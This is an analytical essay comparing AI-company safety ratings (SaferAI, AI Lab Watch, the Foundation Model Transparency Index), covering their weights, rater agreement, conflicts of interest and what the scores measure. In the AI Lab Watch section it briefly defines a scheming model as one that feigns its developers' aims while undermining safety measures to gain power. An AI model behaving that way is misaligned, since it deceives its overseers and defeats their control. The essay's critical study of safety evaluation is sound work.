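| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

SaferAI calls its criteria an aspirational benchmark, so its percentages are not comparable to exam marks, where 34% is a fail and a good student gets 80%. Some of the criteria describe things that no AI company does. For example, all 12 companies scored 0% for stating their risk tolerance fully in numbers, as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity.

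SaferAI considers risk tolerance the most important part of the exercise, for reasons it gave in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post about the first edition. Suppose two people disagree about whether a company's safeguards are strong enough. One thinks an attack that kills over a million people is quite likely despite the safeguards, while the other puts the chance at 5%. They still have to decide whether 5% is acceptable, and a company that sets a safety threshold has already made that decision, even if it hasn't written it down. SaferAI points to the nuclear industry, whose first numerical risk estimates were poor but improved once experts had to publish their methods and face criticism.

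AI companies, however, have much less to base such numbers on. SaferAI itself said in 2024 that there was little public research on using a model's capabilities to estimate the probability of harm. A low score here may mean that a company has neglected a known practice, or that nobody yet knows how to do what the criterion asks well.

The peer ceiling is meant to show how much companies could achieve now. SaferAI takes the highest score that any company got on each criterion and combines these scores using the usual weights. This describes an imaginary company that has, among other things, G42's management risk committee (90%), OpenAI's safety advisory group (90%) and Anthropic's schedule for testing its models (100%). It would score 54%, three times the median.

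SaferAI gives the ceiling as 51% in some places and 54% in others. The 51% comes from using 28%, the best score of any single company, as the ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation. Combining the best score on each criterion gives 39% for that dimension. The average across the four dimensions is then (47 + 39 + 54 + 75) / 4 = 53.75%, so 54% fits the definition of the ceiling.

In governance, the ceiling of 75% is far above the median of 20%, which suggests to SaferAI that good practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them. The ceiling in risk analysis is much lower, so in SaferAI's view companies may have to invent methods before they can adopt them.

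The ceiling, which takes the highest of the 12 companies' scores on each criterion, is probably somewhat too high. If individual scores contain errors in both directions, picking the highest will tend to select the generous ones. Also, on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI treats as leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). SaferAI acknowledges that such companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

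### Anthropic's lead over OpenAI

Anthropic scores one point higher than OpenAI overall, but OpenAI scores higher in identification and analysis. Anthropic leads by 3 points in treatment and by 14 in governance, so the order depends on how much weight governance gets.

Let g be the weight of governance, and let the other three dimensions share the rest equally. Anthropic averages 29.33 on those three and OpenAI 32.67, so

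Anthropic = 49g + 29.33(1 − g)

OpenAI = 35g + 32.67(1 − g)

The two scores are equal when 14g = 3.33(1 − g), which gives g = 3.33/17.33 = 0.19. OpenAI overtakes Anthropic if governance counts for less than about 19% of the total.

| Weight of governance | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.3 | 32.7 |
| 10% | 31.3 | 32.9 |
| 25% (as published) | 34.3 | 33.3 |
| 40% | 37.2 | 33.6 |

A weight of 15% for governance would be defensible. SaferAI gave governance no weight in the 2024 edition because it influences everything else in the rating, so adding it might count the same strengths twice. SaferAI has since added governance as a fourth dimension, but this does not refute the earlier argument. If good governance does lead companies to write better plans for testing and safeguards, Anthropic gets credit for its governance twice.

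A single criterion can also determine which company ranks first. When the totals are recalculated from the individual scores without rounding, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 1.1 points. Anthropic scored 100% and OpenAI 0% on the criterion for committing to test models at set intervals of time and computing power. That difference is worth 1.25 points overall, so OpenAI would rank first if the two had scored the same on it.

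The ranking is much firmer elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI both score at least nine points higher than any of the other ten companies, and no reasonable weighting would bring Cohere near them. For most purposes, the useful result is that these two have clearly more detailed frameworks than the rest.

### One scorer per criterion, and published reasons

One researcher gave the initial scores for identification, analysis and treatment, and another gave those for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for sound reasoning and consistency between companies, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained.

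This procedure catches mistakes, but it doesn't measure how closely two people would agree if they scored the frameworks separately. A reviewer who sees a score of 50% with a plausible reason beside it may accept it, even if they would have chosen 25% on their own. SaferAI publishes no agreement rate, Cohen's kappa or count of how many scores the reviewers changed.

Governance scores range from 7% to 49%, while risk analysis scores range only from 5% to 28%. This wider spread gives governance more influence on the ranking than its nominal weight suggests. Companies may really differ more in governance, or the researcher who scored it may have used more of the scale than the one who scored risk analysis. Readers cannot tell which from the published figures, because nobody scored both dimensions from scratch.

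The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a scoring sheet from July 2025, provides some evidence about how repeatable the scores are. It uses SaferAI's main headings and weights for the identification dimension. Two of its criteria, the ones that count for 5% each, have nearly the same wording as in the later assessment.

| Criterion | Company | July 2025 sheet | Later assessment |
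|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the main known risks | Anthropic | 50% | 50% |
| | OpenAI | 50% | 75% |
| | Meta | 25% | 25% |
| Justifies the risks it leaves out | Anthropic | 10% | 25% |
| | OpenAI | 10% | 50% |
| | Meta | 0% | 10% |

SaferAI lists xAI and Google DeepMind as the only companies that updated their frameworks during its assessment, so both sets of scores for these three companies are probably based on the same documents. OpenAI's two increases add 3.25 points to its overall score, about three times Anthropic's lead. The checklists may have become more precise between the two sets of scores, which would explain part of this large change for apparently unchanged documents.

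The second criterion also shows how hard the judgements are. OpenAI scored 50% on it and Meta 10%, although SaferAI credits both companies with stating their criteria for including a risk and faults both for not explaining why the risks they excluded fail those criteria.

However, SaferAI publishes its work, so anyone can find and question this difference. A company that disagrees with a score can point to a sentence in its framework that SaferAI overlooked, and a reader who rejects the weights can apply others, as in the calculation above. Neither is possible with the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's Index. For checking a particular score, SaferAI's openness is more useful than an agreement statistic would be.

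SaferAI's written reasons for its scores are less useful for judging the rating as a whole. Few people will read 100,000 words, and a persuasive reason for one score doesn't rule out an equally persuasive reason for a slightly higher or lower one. With fairly little work, SaferAI could test whether another rater would give similar scores by having someone outside the team score 100 of the 780 items without seeing the first results.

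### Comparisons between editions

The 2024 edition rated companies from 0 to 5 on three dimensions, using all their public documents. SaferAI then limited the evidence to companies' safety frameworks, reasoning that a framework is a continuing commitment, while a research paper or a report on one model may describe something the company did once. It also thought the old method favoured large companies that publish a lot, and noted that even a single company's reports on its models vary in depth.

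These are good reasons for the changes, but the changes make the two editions hard to compare. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) described Meta's score of 22% as an improvement on 14% the year before. Meta had published its first safety framework between the two editions, and that may well be a real improvement. But SaferAI had also changed the evidence, the scale and the criteria. The new governance dimension doesn't explain the rise, since Meta's current score would be slightly higher without it, at 23%. Nobody can say how much of the rise came from changes at Meta rather than from SaferAI's other changes to its method.

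Comparisons within the second edition are more informative, because SaferAI promised to keep its method fixed from then on. SaferAI found that both companies that updated their frameworks had weakened some commitments. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but its August version says only that it may show outsiders unredacted publications. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly as AI research progressing at twice its 2020–2024 rate, but later changed this to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". SaferAI lowered the related scores, but noted that a company can simplify its public text without changing what it does internally.

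Companies revise their frameworks faster than SaferAI updates its ratings. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by the end of May 2026. Version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Version 2.2 had scored 50% on the criterion about halting development. Lowering that score to 10% would reduce Anthropic's overall rating by 1.3 percentage points, enough to put it behind OpenAI if nothing else changed, though the new version may gain points on other criteria.

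### SaferAI's part in writing G42's framework

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, ranks third with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI discloses in footnotes to its assessment that it contributed to the writing of G42's framework. On its website, G42 describes the framework as built "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR", an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. In its press release, G42 credits the two organisations with helping to shape its governance and its strategies for reducing risk.

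G42 does best on governance, where its 38% is second only to Anthropic's. It scored 90% for its management risk committee, its yearly external audits and its channels for employees to report problems. Without the governance dimension, G42 would average just under 20% and fall to fifth place.

An organisation that advises a company on its safety framework will naturally recommend what it believes good frameworks contain, and its rating criteria reward the same things. G42 may therefore have scored well because it followed SaferAI's good advice, even if SaferAI wasn't generous in its rating. In that case, the score is evidence that companies can meet the criteria if they try, but it isn't independent evidence that G42's framework is better than Meta's.

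Disclosure lets readers make that allowance, and the published reasons let them check G42's scores against the text. A better safeguard would have been to have G42 scored by someone who had no part in the framework. A rater that helps companies improve has an interest in showing that they did well, a risk also familiar from other industries.

### Commitments on paper

SaferAI rates what companies write, which it says may differ from what they do. Its scores can therefore overstate or understate a company's actual practice. xAI scored 75% for reporting its risks to the public, yet it released Grok 4 without the usual safety report, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. Anthropic scored 0% for looking for unknown risks through open-ended testing. It had published research describing such tests in 2022, but its framework does not commit it to continuing them.

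The rating is also a weak measure of whether a commitment is any good. A company can score well for defining the capability level at which it will add safeguards, even if that level is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. It can also get credit for promising an external audit and then hire an auditor with too little expertise.

Press coverage can easily blur the distinction between a company's written framework and its actual practices. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) correctly explained that SaferAI had reviewed the companies' frameworks, but its headline refers to their practices. A company with careful staff could also get a low score if its framework is vague.

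SaferAI defends its criteria as things a company ought to put in writing. A written framework lets outsiders see, before a dangerous model exists, what the company has said it will do, which unwritten good practice can't do. Written commitments are also gaining legal force. Under California's SB-53, large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own published frameworks.

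That law may make the rating more accurate by giving companies more reason to keep their promises. It may also lead them to promise less. A lawyer worried about fines would change "we will" to "we may", and SaferAI would lower the score even if the company's engineers worked as before.

### Grading by survey, Delphi study or audit

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a different design that could address several of these weaknesses. It has seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Two cover effectiveness: whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and whether it allows for uncertainty. Three cover adherence, including how likely the company is to comply. The last two cover transparency and outside scrutiny.

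These questions are closer to what most people want to know than whether a framework contains a checklist item, but they are harder to answer consistently. Alaga and colleagues warn that graders may disagree, especially in the middle of the scale, and that few people have the expertise to do the grading. SaferAI's narrower criteria are an attempt to avoid these problems, but they reveal less about quality.

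The rubric comes with three ways of applying it:

| Method | How it works | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade each criterion separately | Shows the average and how far the graders differ | A fixed questionnaire leaves little room for discussion |
| Delphi study | Experts grade, see each other's anonymised reasons, discuss them in a workshop and may then revise | Brings out arguments that one grader would miss | Takes time, and people may follow the best-known expert |
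| Audit | Independent auditors see confidential documents, interview staff and may watch safety tests | Can compare the framework with what the company does | Expensive, and depends on the company's cooperation |

A survey would provide the measure of agreement that SaferAI lacks, as would a Delphi study if the organisers published the grades from both before and after the discussion. Only an audit could have established whether xAI was keeping its promise on evaluation results before it released Grok 4. But auditors would probably have to sign confidentiality agreements, so readers might get a better-informed grade with fewer of the reasons behind it.

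Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade. A framework with an F for both effectiveness criteria and an A for everything else would not deserve praise, but an average would make it look respectable. If graders do want one number, they suggest multiplying the three categories together, each with its own weight:

(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

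Multiplication limits this problem, as the OECD's geometric average does. But the weights in this formula don't affect the ranking, because together they multiply every company's score by the same number. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise the effectiveness score to a higher power.

SaferAI expects frameworks that score well on its 65 criteria to do well on broader rubrics, such as the one by Alaga and colleagues. It has not tested this prediction, and Alaga and colleagues graded only five invented frameworks, as an illustration. Having the same experts apply both sets of criteria would show whether SaferAI's detailed checklist measures a framework's quality or mainly its thoroughness.

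## AI Lab Watch: a scorecard kept by one person

One person, Zach Stein-Perlman, chose the criteria, set the weights and gave every score at AI Lab Watch, whereas SaferAI had two researchers score the frameworks and two more review the results. Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI governance, launched the scorecard in 2024 with no funding and no affiliation to any organisation. In May 2025 he replaced it with a new version, announced in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025). He had redone the content from scratch, and Lightcone, which runs the internet forum LessWrong, had designed the site. He also started AI Safety Claims Analysis, a site about companies' tests for dangerous capabilities in their models. He stopped maintaining both sites in September 2025.

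### Seven categories and their weights

Stein-Perlman began with actions that companies could take against extreme risks, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities or giving outside safety researchers deep access to them. He then collected public information on what each company was doing, scored it, and grouped the criteria into seven categories. The weights reflect how important he thought each item was for safety at the time, and how much could be learned about it from the criteria. A copy of AI Lab Watch (2025) preserves the scores as of 13 July 2025.

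| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
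| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Overall | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. Extreme security means protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, even from the best state hackers.

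The overall score is a weighted average. Meta's comes from only three categories:

0.27 × 1 + 0.21 × 2 + 0.14 × 28 = 4.61, or 5% after rounding

The same sum reproduces the published total for every company except DeepSeek, which comes out at 1.54% instead of 1%. Rounding in the category scores could explain the difference. The order of the top three is fairly robust, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI keep their places whichever category is left out. Lower down, Meta's lead over xAI disappears if all seven categories count equally, because both then average 4.4%.

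### Meta's 1% for risk assessment

Risk assessment has the largest weight. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, experiments on whether a model makes people better at causing harm, and preparations to check whether models will behave well when the stakes are high. Meta scored 1% in this category, although it had published tests of its models' hacking abilities. Stein-Perlman's articles from the same months explain why he gave Meta so little credit.

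The main problem was elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), Stein-Perlman describes hacking tests on which Meta's models did badly. Meta concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Other researchers then let the models reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. In the next version of its tests, Meta mentioned the missing reasoning and tools as a limitation but kept the same method.

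Meta had disclosed little else. Stein-Perlman noted in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking risks but did not share the results. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary written when Meta published its safety framework, found no details on risk assessment in the framework.

This evidence supports a low score, but not 1% in particular. xAI also got 1%, and Stein-Perlman had written in May that xAI ran no tests for dangerous capabilities. Another rater might give Meta some credit for testing, and a score of 20% would more than double its total, from 4.6% to 9.7%. The 1% score is also defensible, because a badly run test can falsely reassure people that a model is safe.

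Stein-Perlman found similar faults at the leading companies. Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, while the evaluator METR had earlier got 0.51 from the previous model. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. OpenAI said its models could not yet meaningfully help novices create biological threats. But its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the four tests it reported, and OpenAI did not explain how it reached that conclusion.

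These companies at least published results that an outsider could criticise, which is probably one reason they scored between 29% and 44%. The differences between their scores are harder to justify from the articles, where the criticism of Anthropic is not obviously milder than the criticism of OpenAI. OpenAI would have overtaken Google DeepMind overall if it had scored 46% instead of 32% for risk assessment.

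In June 2025 Stein-Perlman argued that the companies had not shown their models to be safe, and later events gave him some support. Later that summer he reported, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. This suggests that the earlier models had been close to having such capabilities, which the companies' reports had not made clear. It doesn't prove that those models were dangerous, because models had improved in the meantime.

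### How much open weights cost Meta

Meta was the best-known American company releasing open-weight models, and the 2024 scorecard had penalised such releases heavily. One criterion required companies to keep their most powerful models private, offer them through an API (which lets customers use a model without getting a copy), or name a risk level at which they would stop releasing weights. But other criteria required safeguards that work only if the company controls access. Readers objected that this penalised openness even when a model was harmless, and one who had advised on the project agreed that it was a mistake. Stein-Perlman accepted that something was wrong. One suggested remedy was to give credit for a credible plan to restrict access once models become dangerous.

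The 2025 version is closer to that. It asks companies to prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse through an API "once models are capable of enabling catastrophic harm". Openness still counts against a company at that point. As Stein-Perlman argued later in 2025, preventing misuse then requires both safeguards on the API and security that keeps extremists from getting the weights. A company that publishes the weights gives up that security, and anyone with a copy can avoid the API safeguards.

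Meta scored 0% on both misuse prevention and extreme security, which together make up 24% of the overall score. How much these zeros lowered its overall score depends on what it would otherwise have earned in those categories.

| Meta's treatment on misuse and security | Meta's overall score |
|---|---|
| 0% on both, as published | 4.6% |
| Both categories left out, other weights scaled up | 6.1% |
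| The best score of any company on each | 6.7% |
| Full marks on both | 28.6% |

The treatment of open weights lowered Meta's score by about two points at most, because no company scored above 12% in either category. It may not have lowered the score at all, since xAI kept its best models closed and also scored 0% in both. In principle, though, the treatment could decide the whole ranking, because full marks in both categories would put Meta first, ahead of Anthropic.

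Openness probably helped Meta in another category, boosting safety research, which rewards giving outside researchers deep access, as published weights do. This category contributed 3.9 of Meta's 4.6 points. The copy of the scorecard does not divide those points between access and Meta's own research, so openness could have raised or lowered Meta's total. Meta's leading models have since become closed, so the scores no longer describe its position.

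### Stein-Perlman's own choices

Stein-Perlman decided which companies to rate, what they should do, how much each action mattered and how well they had done it. He called the weights and the scores on particular criteria "largely judgment calls". He introduced himself on the site as someone worried that powerful AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and his categories follow from that worry. None covers present-day harms such as bias. The 2024 version had a section on companies' internal governance, but the 2025 version does not have one.

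One critic of the first version thought it focused too much on AI systems escaping human control and too little on biological weapons. He also complained that it gave credit for closely related alignment work in three places. Someone who shared Stein-Perlman's fears might choose similar categories, but this critic, who also worked on AI risk, preferred different ones.

These priorities affected the companies' scores more than their ranking. The scheming category had the second-largest weight, but all seven companies scored between 2% and 8% on it, so it accounted for at most 1.3 points of the difference between any two companies' overall scores. The category for boosting safety research had two thirds of that weight and accounted for up to 9.5 points. Someone who thinks scheming is unlikely and leaves it out would give every company except DeepSeek a better score, without changing the ranking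 much.

A second rater could check the parts that rest on documents, such as whether Meta published its Llama 4 results or whether a company's plan meets a criterion. Outsiders can also check the arithmetic. In 2024 a reader asked for a way to try other weights, and Stein-Perlman made a spreadsheet. Some totals in it were one point higher than on the site, probably because the site rounded down.

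Security is much harder to check. Several readers thought the 2024 security scores were backwards, since Google has far more experience protecting valuable data than Anthropic or OpenAI. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but said he could not find objective criteria that would capture it from public information. A second rater with the same documents would have the same problem, so close agreement between the two would not show that the scores were right.

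An independent second opinion on the other categories would still have been useful. Stein-Perlman could also have rescored a few companies some months later to see how consistent his judgement was.

### The argument over the percentages

When Stein-Perlman announced the 2025 scorecard, he said that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw it mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing or any existing substitute, and that a more cautious presentation would lose real information. He did not know of a good way to make them less prominent while keeping their value.

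Another commenter, Anders Lindström, called it silly to base a score on guesswork. When others disagreed, he asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody in the discussion answered.

OpenAI scored 37% for boosting safety research, which means it earned 37% of the credit available on the criteria in that category, after weighting. A score of 100% would mean that a company did everything Stein-Perlman had listed, and he said the list was not exhaustive. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how likely a company is to be safe, or what share of its duties it has fulfilled. A reader of the scorecard's first version had similarly pointed out that a company could rank first and still cause a catastrophe.

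Oliver Habryka, who worked on the site's design, defended the numbers as a guide to the text behind them. Readers can click on any cell for details, and he thought they could decide where to look first by finding unusually high or low scores and the categories where companies differ most. Without the table, he argued, they would face a huge amount of prose. This justifies having a table better than it justifies using percentages. The gap between Anthropic's 68% and xAI's 0% on safety research is informative, but five companies got 2% for preventing scheming, and it is hard to see what 0% or 4% would have meant instead. Labels such as "almost nothing" and "substantial" would have implied less precision, though they would also have hidden some real differences.

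### One rater or a panel

Stein-Perlman was fast because he worked alone. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* page, an entry in a newsletter directory, shows that he read OpenAI's safety report on ChatGPT Agent and added a page about it to his second site within about a week of the product's release. Gathering evidence for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) took three months, and grading took another two weeks. Its panel meets twice a year, so it can't respond to each new model.

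A single rater also applies one person's standard to every company, whereas the institute's panel changes between editions and its members grade different domains. Using one rater makes comparisons between companies more consistent, but it also repeats that rater's mistakes across companies. If Stein-Perlman was too harsh on poor elicitation, he was probably too harsh on every company, and there were no other raters' scores to offset his.

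His expertise shows in details that a generalist would miss. He noticed, for instance, that Anthropic used a biology test for Claude 4 without mentioning that it had called the same test too easy to rule out danger when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But expertise does not settle how strict the standard should be. When he criticised the companies' tests, one commenter asked who decides what counts as a good test, and another thought Anthropic's thresholds were reasonably defensible.

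It was also clear who was responsible for the scores. Anyone who disputed one could ask Stein-Perlman, who often answered in public and conceded points. The institute's reviewers grade confidentially, so nobody can ask one of them to explain a particular grade. But readers who knew Stein-Perlman's name did not always know who he was. One complained that the first site gave no information about him or his credentials. In 2025 another admitted to having thought that he and Hatfield-Dodds were the same person, and therefore that the man comparing AI companies worked at Anthropic.

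The scorecard's most serious weakness was that it depended on one person's time. In 2024 Stein-Perlman planned to keep it up to date, but he was also looking for an institution to take it on, and said that feedback would decide whether he kept giving it most of his time. His newsletter, also called *AI Lab Watch*, has no posts between early November 2024 and mid-April 2025, and its last post came in September 2025. Nine months later, Reletter still listed it as active and weekly. Ratings can go out of date unnoticed too. Anyone who finds the 2025 scores today has to check the date to know that they leave out more than a year of new models and policies.

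### From a personal website to a cited source

Soon after the 2024 launch, Stein-Perlman said the project was not on track to get public attention. He thought a more visible version would need a credible organisation behind it, recognised experts as scorers and less focus on existential risk. He expected someone else to build one soon. The Future of Life Institute published its first Index, with a panel of experts, later that year.

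The institute then helped establish his work as a reference. The Summer 2025 edition of its index listed both of his sites among the most comprehensive related projects, alongside SaferAI's ratings. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) listed them again, although it gave their last updates as 1 and 15 September 2025. Both editions also used his tracker of companies' safety research.

Stein-Perlman had done work that hardly anyone else was doing. He described AI Safety Claims Analysis as "approximately the only analysis" of the companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. An organisation that has to gather evidence on many companies in a few months can use a free collection already sorted by company, whoever made it. It can also check the underlying documents, so it doesn't have to trust his judgement.

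The institute built on Stein-Perlman's list of research but had its own reviewers do the grading. He had given his readers similar advice, writing, "I endorse the words more than the numbers."

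## Yes-or-no scoring by two raters: the Transparency Index and the White House commitments study

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the index in October 2023, with further editions in May 2024 and December 2025. Unlike AI Lab Watch, it has two people score every item independently and reports how often they agreed.

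### One hundred questions and two raters

Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question worth one point. In the latest edition, 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and human labour. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover its use. For example, a company gets a point for disclosing how much energy it used to build the model, whether the figure is high or low.

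A high score therefore doesn't mean that a company is safe, or even that it is open about safety. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the Index's history, and OpenAI scored 35. But on the ten indicators about risks and the measures against them, OpenAI earned seven points and IBM nine, while Google earned three and Meta one. OpenAI's total is low mostly because it disclosed almost nothing about its data and computing power.

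Two members of the team score each indicator and discuss any difference until they agree. The company then sees its scores, with the reasons, and can contest them. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) reports that all ten companies replied that year. Eight of them contested 70 scores in total and gained ten points between them. Replies had a much larger effect in the latest edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), reports that scores rose by 9.71 points on average at this stage, and those of AI21 Labs by 19. Companies could now clarify or add to what they had disclosed, whereas in 2023 they could only point to information that was already public.

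A five-member advisory board, including the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu, helps with the design and presentation of the Index, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The board reviewed the new indicators in 2025, but the research team does the scoring.

The raters agreed on most scores in every edition:

| Edition | Companies | Scores | Disagreements | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa |
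|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.67 (published) |
| 2024 | 14 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | 0.70 (estimate) |
| 2025 | 13 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | 0.78 (estimate) |

The estimates assume that both raters answered yes at the same rate as in the final scores. For 2023 the same method gives 0.68, close to the published 0.67. The 2025 estimate is probably slightly too high, because some of the raters' noes were changed to yeses after the companies replied.

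These are good results, but in 2025 they measure how consistently two people score the same file of evidence. Errors can also arise in finding that evidence. For six companies that submitted no report, the team searched for public information itself and also had an AI agent search the same sources. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found on 8. Two raters with the same incomplete file will agree on a zero that the company doesn't deserve. Two teams that gathered evidence separately would probably agree less than 89.4% of the time.

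### From 37 to 58 to 41

The Index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Changes to the Index explain a large part of both the rise and the fall, though some companies did become much more open and then less open again.

The indicators stayed the same between 2023 and 2024, but the source of the evidence changed. The team searched for public information in 2023, then asked companies in 2024 to submit reports, which could include things they had never published. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, calculate that this previously unpublished information added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it the average would have been about 44, so it accounts for roughly two thirds of the rise. The rest could come from information companies published between the two rounds, newer models, or documents the team overlooked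 in 2023. New companies explain almost none of the rise, because the six newcomers scored only about one point less on average than the eight that returned.

Three companies were scored on the same model both times. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75, Meta from 54 to 60 and OpenAI from 48 to 49. Because the models were the same, these increases reflect only changes in what people outside the companies could learn about them.

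The drop in 2025 is harder to interpret because the team changed both the indicators and the list of companies. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and 9 stayed the same. Many became stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for. A few became easier, such as those that now require only the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

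About 11 points of the Transparency Index's 17-point decline came from rating different companies, and about 6 from lower scores at the same ones. The nine companies in both editions averaged 55.3 in the first and 49.2 in the second. The five that left after 2024 had averaged 62.6, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

Six companies have been in all three editions:

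| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |
| Average of all companies | 37 | 58 | 41 |

(One passage by Wan and colleagues gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in 2025, but only 46 and 31 are consistent with the published average.)

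All six rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. They fell by more than the group of nine did because that group also includes IBM, which gained 31 points, and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, which gained 16.

Stricter indicators could have lowered every company's score a little, but they don't explain well why Meta lost 29 points and Google lost 6. Both were scored on the same indicators, though the new ones may have suited some companies better than others. There is also direct evidence that companies disclosed less. OpenAI named its provider of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta had said how many chips it used to train Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave only the chip type and total hours, and it published no technical report.

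It is unknown how much these changes affected the scores. The team could find out by also scoring the 2025 disclosures on the 2024 indicators, at least for the nine companies in both editions.

Mistral's scores of 55 in 2024 and 18 in 2025 are also hard to compare because they are for different models. In 2024 companies chose which of their models the team would score, and Mistral was scored on Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone can download. It submitted no report in 2025, and the team scored it on Medium 3, a closed model. Bommasani and colleagues had warned in 2024 that a company might pick its most transparent model instead of its most important one. It's unclear how much of the 37-point drop comes from Mistral becoming less open and how much from the change of model.

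### Whether the Index changed what companies disclose

The best evidence that it did comes from 2024, when every company disclosed something new. Companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, 233 pieces in all. The company Writer revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. AI21 Labs published its first model card (a short document describing a model) for a model already on the market.

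Showing that a rating caused a company to do anything is usually very hard, because companies rarely explain their decisions. The link is unusually direct here, because companies answered the team's questions in reports written for the Index. But other pressures also helped, since some companies said they took part because their customers wanted to know how transparent their products were.

The new information varied in value. The largest share concerned the human labour behind training data, and much of that consisted of companies saying they used none. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

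The effect may also not last. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave figures for its model's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions, but it gave none for its next model. Of the companies the team contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025.

A comparison group would help, as in an example from face recognition that Bommasani and colleagues cite. In 2017 researchers tested three commercial systems and found that they worked much worse for some demographic groups than others. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, those three had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two systems tested for the first time had gaps about as large as the original three had in 2017. The first test therefore seems to have led to the improvement.

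The eight companies that were also in the 2023 Index scored only about one point higher in 2024 than the six that were not. Being asked for a report in 2024 therefore appears to have raised companies' scores more than getting a low score in 2023 did.

### Points for effort

A common worry is that such ratings reward companies for working on the rating. In 2025 the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the six whose reports the team wrote. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points. Wan and colleagues accept that scores depend considerably on the effort a company puts in.

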